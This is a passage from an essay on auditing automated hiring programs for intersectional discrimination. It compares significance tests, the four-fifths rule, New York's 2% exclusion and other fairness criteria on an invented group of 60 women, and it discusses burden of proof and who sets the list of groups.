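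A significance test gives a p-value, the probability of a deviation at least this large if the true rate for these women were 30%. Here it is about 0.01. For a single group, that is fairly strong evidence. But among programs that treated all 40 groups identically, more than one in three would show a deviation this rare for some group. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/40, or 0.00125, so the result is no longer significant.

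Whether the result still counts as a violation after correction depends on the test. The usual large-sample test calculates the standard error from the group's own 15% rate, which gives a p-value of about 0.0011, just under the corrected threshold. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* reserves that test for counts larger than the nine women selected here. The paper's Bayesian alternative puts the group's rate between about 4 and 22 percentage points below everyone else's. That counts as a violation if the auditor tests only this group, but not after correcting for 40 groups.

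The four-fifths ratio is 15/35, or 0.43, so the program clearly fails. One more selection would raise the ratio only to 0.48. But comparing the lowest of 40 groups with the highest is a harsh standard. If every group had 250 members and a true selection rate of 30%, the observed rates would typically run from about 24% to 36%, a ratio of about 0.65, so a fair program would usually fail. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, which calculates error rates for two and three groups, concludes that the rule misses many real cases of discrimination and often fails fair procedures.

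An employer might never have to calculate the ratio. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces American law on discrimination at work. According to its *Questions & Answers* on the 1978 guidelines, employers need not compare subgroups such as Black women and white men, but they must keep records, and the apparent exclusion of a subgroup may suggest discrimination. New York City requires ratios for combined groups, but an auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

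That cut-off has odd results. *The Rules of the City of New York* include a worked example with 168 applicants, in which four men make up 2.4% of the data, so the auditor must calculate a ratio for them. One different decision would move that ratio from 1.00 to 0.67. Yet in the invented case, the auditor could leave out a group of 60.

Differential fairness has no minimum group size, so it covers these women. The natural logarithm of 0.35/0.15 is about 0.85, nearly four times the 0.223 that corresponds to the four-fifths rule. A guarantee limited to groups above 5% of the population does not cover them. A bias bounty with a minimum gain of 0.01 could not accept a submission on their behalf either, because even a model that corrected wrong decisions about all 60 of them would gain only 0.006.

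The non-additivity rule depends on the rates for single attributes. Suppose the program selects 29.5% of all women, and 20 of the 120 applicants of this background, or 16.7%. Adding the two gaps to the overall rate predicts

30 − 0.5 − 13.3 = 16.2%

for women of this background. Their actual rate is 15%, a difference of less than one person, so there is no sign of a separate intersectional effect and the auditor can stop dividing.

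The auditor should then look at all 120 people. At the overall rate, the program would have selected 36 of them, but it selected 20. The p-value is about 0.001, which is significant even after a correction for twenty backgrounds lowers the threshold to 0.0025. Dividing the applicants by sex had halved the sample and doubled the number of tests. But if the auditor tests the 2 sexes, 20 backgrounds and 40 combined groups together, the threshold falls to 0.0008, and even the larger group's result is not significant.

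None of these figures shows whether the women were as well qualified as the people the program preferred. Testing individual fairness would require comparing the women with similar applicants, which requires a measure of similarity. Ferrara describes CONDOR, a related test for rankings. It removes from both the ranking and the protected attributes whatever the applicants' job-related features explain, then checks whether the two are still associated. Someone who follows Kong would also ask how those features came to count as merit. If the program took points off for foreign degrees, an auditor could learn this from its design, regardless of how many women had applied.

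### Ten times as many women

Now suppose the group has 600 members and the program selects 90 of them, still 15%. In the middle column below, the total number of applicants stays at 10,000. In the last column it rises to 100,000, so the group's share stays at 0.6%. The other rates do not change.

| Rule | 60 of 10,000 | 600 of 10,000 | 600 of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size weighting, tolerance 0.005 | Passes (0.0009) | Fails (0.009) | Passes (0.0009) |
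| Significance test, corrected for 40 groups | No finding | Disparity found | Disparity found |
| Four-fifths ratio | Fails (0.43) | Fails (0.43) | Fails (0.43) |
| The same ratio with a 2% exclusion | May be omitted | Fails (0.43) | May be omitted |
| Differential fairness, limit 0.223 | Fails (0.85) | Fails (0.85) | Fails (0.85) |
| Guarantee for groups above 5% | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
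| Bias bounty, minimum gain 0.01 | Cannot qualify | Can qualify | Cannot qualify |
| Non-additivity, 16% predicted | No separate effect | No separate effect | No separate effect |

A group can be "covered" without the program failing. Guarantees of this kind usually concern accuracy, so the auditor would need to know how well the applicants would have done. A bounty submission for 600 women in 10,000 would also have to improve accuracy, cutting the women's error rate by about 17 points.

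The ratios are the same in every column. The significance test depends on the number of women, and four of the other rules depend on their share of the applicants. In the last column the auditor can measure the women's rate to within about 3 points, but the program still passes under size weighting. The non-additivity result doesn't change, because confirming a gap of about one point would take roughly 10,000 women, and even 600 is too few.

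With 10,000 applicants and a rate of 15%, the corrected test starts to detect the disparity at about 100 women. The New York exclusion ends at 200, the company fails under size weighting from 334, and the 5% guarantee begins at 500. A company with 400 such applicants would therefore fail under size weighting, but the 5% guarantee would not protect those women. Globus-Harris and colleagues mention both ways of relaxing a standard for small groups, gradually or with a cut-off, as options for a designer.

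### Are small groups owed equal protection?

Size weighting measures total harm. The 60 women lose nine interviews. If the program instead selected 29% of 5,000 women, they would lose 50, and their weighted disparity would be 0.005, more than five times that of the 60. A ratio measures the effect on each person's chances. Each of the 60 women has half the average applicant's chance of an interview, while each of the 5,000 would have close to the average chance.

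A company that can fix only one problem has a reason to begin with the 50 interviews. But an applicant can't judge whether the program treats people like her fairly by how few of them there are. This supports the principle of minimal justice that Himmelreich and colleagues defend, under which the standard must not be lower for some groups than for others.

Part of this dispute is factual, because statisticians can calculate how many people an estimate needs. The 600 women in the last column are enough, so a lack of data is no reason to pass the program. But more data won't resolve whether fairness is owed equally to each person or depends mainly on how many people are harmed. An auditor could report both figures, but to give a single pass or fail, they would still have to decide which has priority.

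### Who bears the burden of proof?

The result for the 60 women is suspicious but not conclusive, so the verdict depends on whether the auditor presumes the program fair or unfair. Himmelreich and colleagues' two tests work for any measure on which higher is better. Suppose the auditor requires a selection rate of at least 20% for every group. The plausible range for these women is about 7% to 23%. The optimist passes the program because the rate might be above 20%, and the pessimist fails it because the rate might be below. With 600 women, the range is 13% to 17%, so both fail the program. Himmelreich and colleagues suggest that the pessimist's presumption may suit uses with greater ethical risks.

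The correction for 40 tests makes a disparity against the women hard to detect. The result meets the corrected threshold only if the program selects six or fewer of the 60. If its true selection rate for them is 15%, that will happen in only 18% of audits, so the auditor will usually miss a disparity that halves their chances. If somebody had complained about the treatment of this group before the audit, the auditor could have tested it alone. Ten or fewer selections would then have been enough, and that would happen in 72% of audits.

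American regulators may disregard a poor ratio based on small numbers, but they also decline to rely mainly on significance tests, which would probably fail to confirm even a large real difference when there are few selections. Employers cannot count on avoiding suspicion by collecting no data. Under the EEOC (2024) guidelines, if an employer has not kept the required records and employs fewer members of a group than the labour market would suggest, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records.

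The guidelines also allow evidence from a longer period or from similar uses elsewhere, and such evidence is the obvious way to settle the facts here. If the program selected 9 of another 60 such women the following year, the combined p-value would be about 0.0002, well below the corrected threshold.

Someone must still decide whether the company may use the program during that year. If the program is fair, suspending it delays the company and may require it to pay for another method. If it is unfair, these women lose about nine interviews if the company keeps using it. An auditor can estimate these effects and check whether the human recruiters who would replace the program have a better record. How to weigh a lost interview against a delay is a moral choice. The case for putting the burden on the company is that it chose the program and controls the records. The case for putting it on the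 women's side is stronger when the consequence is a finding of unlawful discrimination than when it is only a further investigation.

### Who chooses the list?

The 60 women appear as a separate group in this audit because the auditor used twenty ethnic backgrounds. A New York audit uses seven racial and ethnic categories, so it would probably have counted the women within a larger group, such as Asian women. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) took these categories from the reports that employers send to the EEOC, according to the DCWP's *Statement of Basis and Purpose of Proposed Rule*.

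The DCWP (2023) added the 2% exclusion after public comments on an earlier draft, according to its notice of the final rules. Commenters included employers, employment agencies, law firms, software developers and advocacy organisations. This process is more open than an auditor's private decision, but groups below 2% have few people who could comment.

The federal categories may soon matter less. Employers with at least 100 workers have had to report the make-up of their workforce every year since 1966. *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection after 60 years* (Olson and Savage, 2026) reports that the EEOC voted 2–1 in July 2026 to propose ending this requirement. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may promote racial stereotyping and encourage employers to discriminate. Former Democratic commissioners and civil rights organisations replied that the agency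 would lose an important way to find patterns of discrimination. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the 1978 guidelines for review.

Evidence could help settle some of this disagreement. Researchers could compare employers that keep such records with similar ones that do not, and see whether the records lead to more discrimination or expose more of it. They could also audit the same programs with seven backgrounds and with twenty, and count the disparities that appear only with the longer list and recur in new data.

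Such studies would show what a list misses, but not who is entitled to write it. An elected legislature can claim to speak for everyone, but it may neglect small minorities. People in the affected groups know more about their own treatment, but they may disagree, and somebody has to decide who represents them. Companies know their programs best and have the most to gain from a short list. A modest version of the community-owned bounties described in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* would let anyone add a group to an audit in advance. In the invented case, adding the group of 60 women this way would have avoided correcting their result for 40 tests.

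### Is every line arbitrary?

Kong argues that any line between relevant and irrelevant groups can be criticised as arbitrary. The invented case seems to support this, since the same women gain protection once their group has 100, 200, 334 or 500 members, depending on the rule. But a rule chosen to suit a particular purpose is not necessarily arbitrary.

An auditor who searches 40 groups for gaps of 15 points can justify a minimum group size of about 100, because smaller groups with such a gap would rarely produce convincing evidence. For gaps of 5 points, the minimum would be nearly 900. A lawyer acting for one of the 60 women needs to examine only her group. A company checking its own program before using it could reasonably investigate every group with a p-value below 0.05, because a false alarm would do it little harm. These people use different stopping rules because they have different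 jobs, and each could explain the rule to somebody who disliked the result.

A company that saw the results and then chose a 2% minimum to hide the worst group would have no such explanation. New York's 2% exclusion is somewhere in between. If its purpose is to avoid unreliable ratios, it is badly designed, since it keeps a group of four but lets a company omit one of 60. A minimum number of people would serve that purpose better.

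The EEOC doesn't require comparisons between subgroups because, it says, procedures with no adverse impact on any race or sex "are unlikely to have an impact against a subgroup". This factual claim can be wrong. In the experiments of Kearns and colleagues described earlier, fairness on single attributes protected combined groups in some datasets but not in others. An employer could test the claim on its own program before relying on it.

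A stopping rule can be partly arbitrary even when the auditor gives reasons for it. Nobody can explain why the minimum group size should be 100 instead of 105, but the auditor can also publish results for groups just below the minimum, so that little depends on the exact number.

Kong could reply that the purpose is also a choice, usually made by the people who commission the audit. This is true, and a company that asks only whether it is likely to be sued will get a list of groups suited to that question. She could also repeat her point that mistreatment can make a group small. Women of this background may have stopped applying because the company has a reputation for rejecting them. The auditor therefore has no reason to write "fair" beside their result, but can write "not enough evidence" and ask why so few applied.
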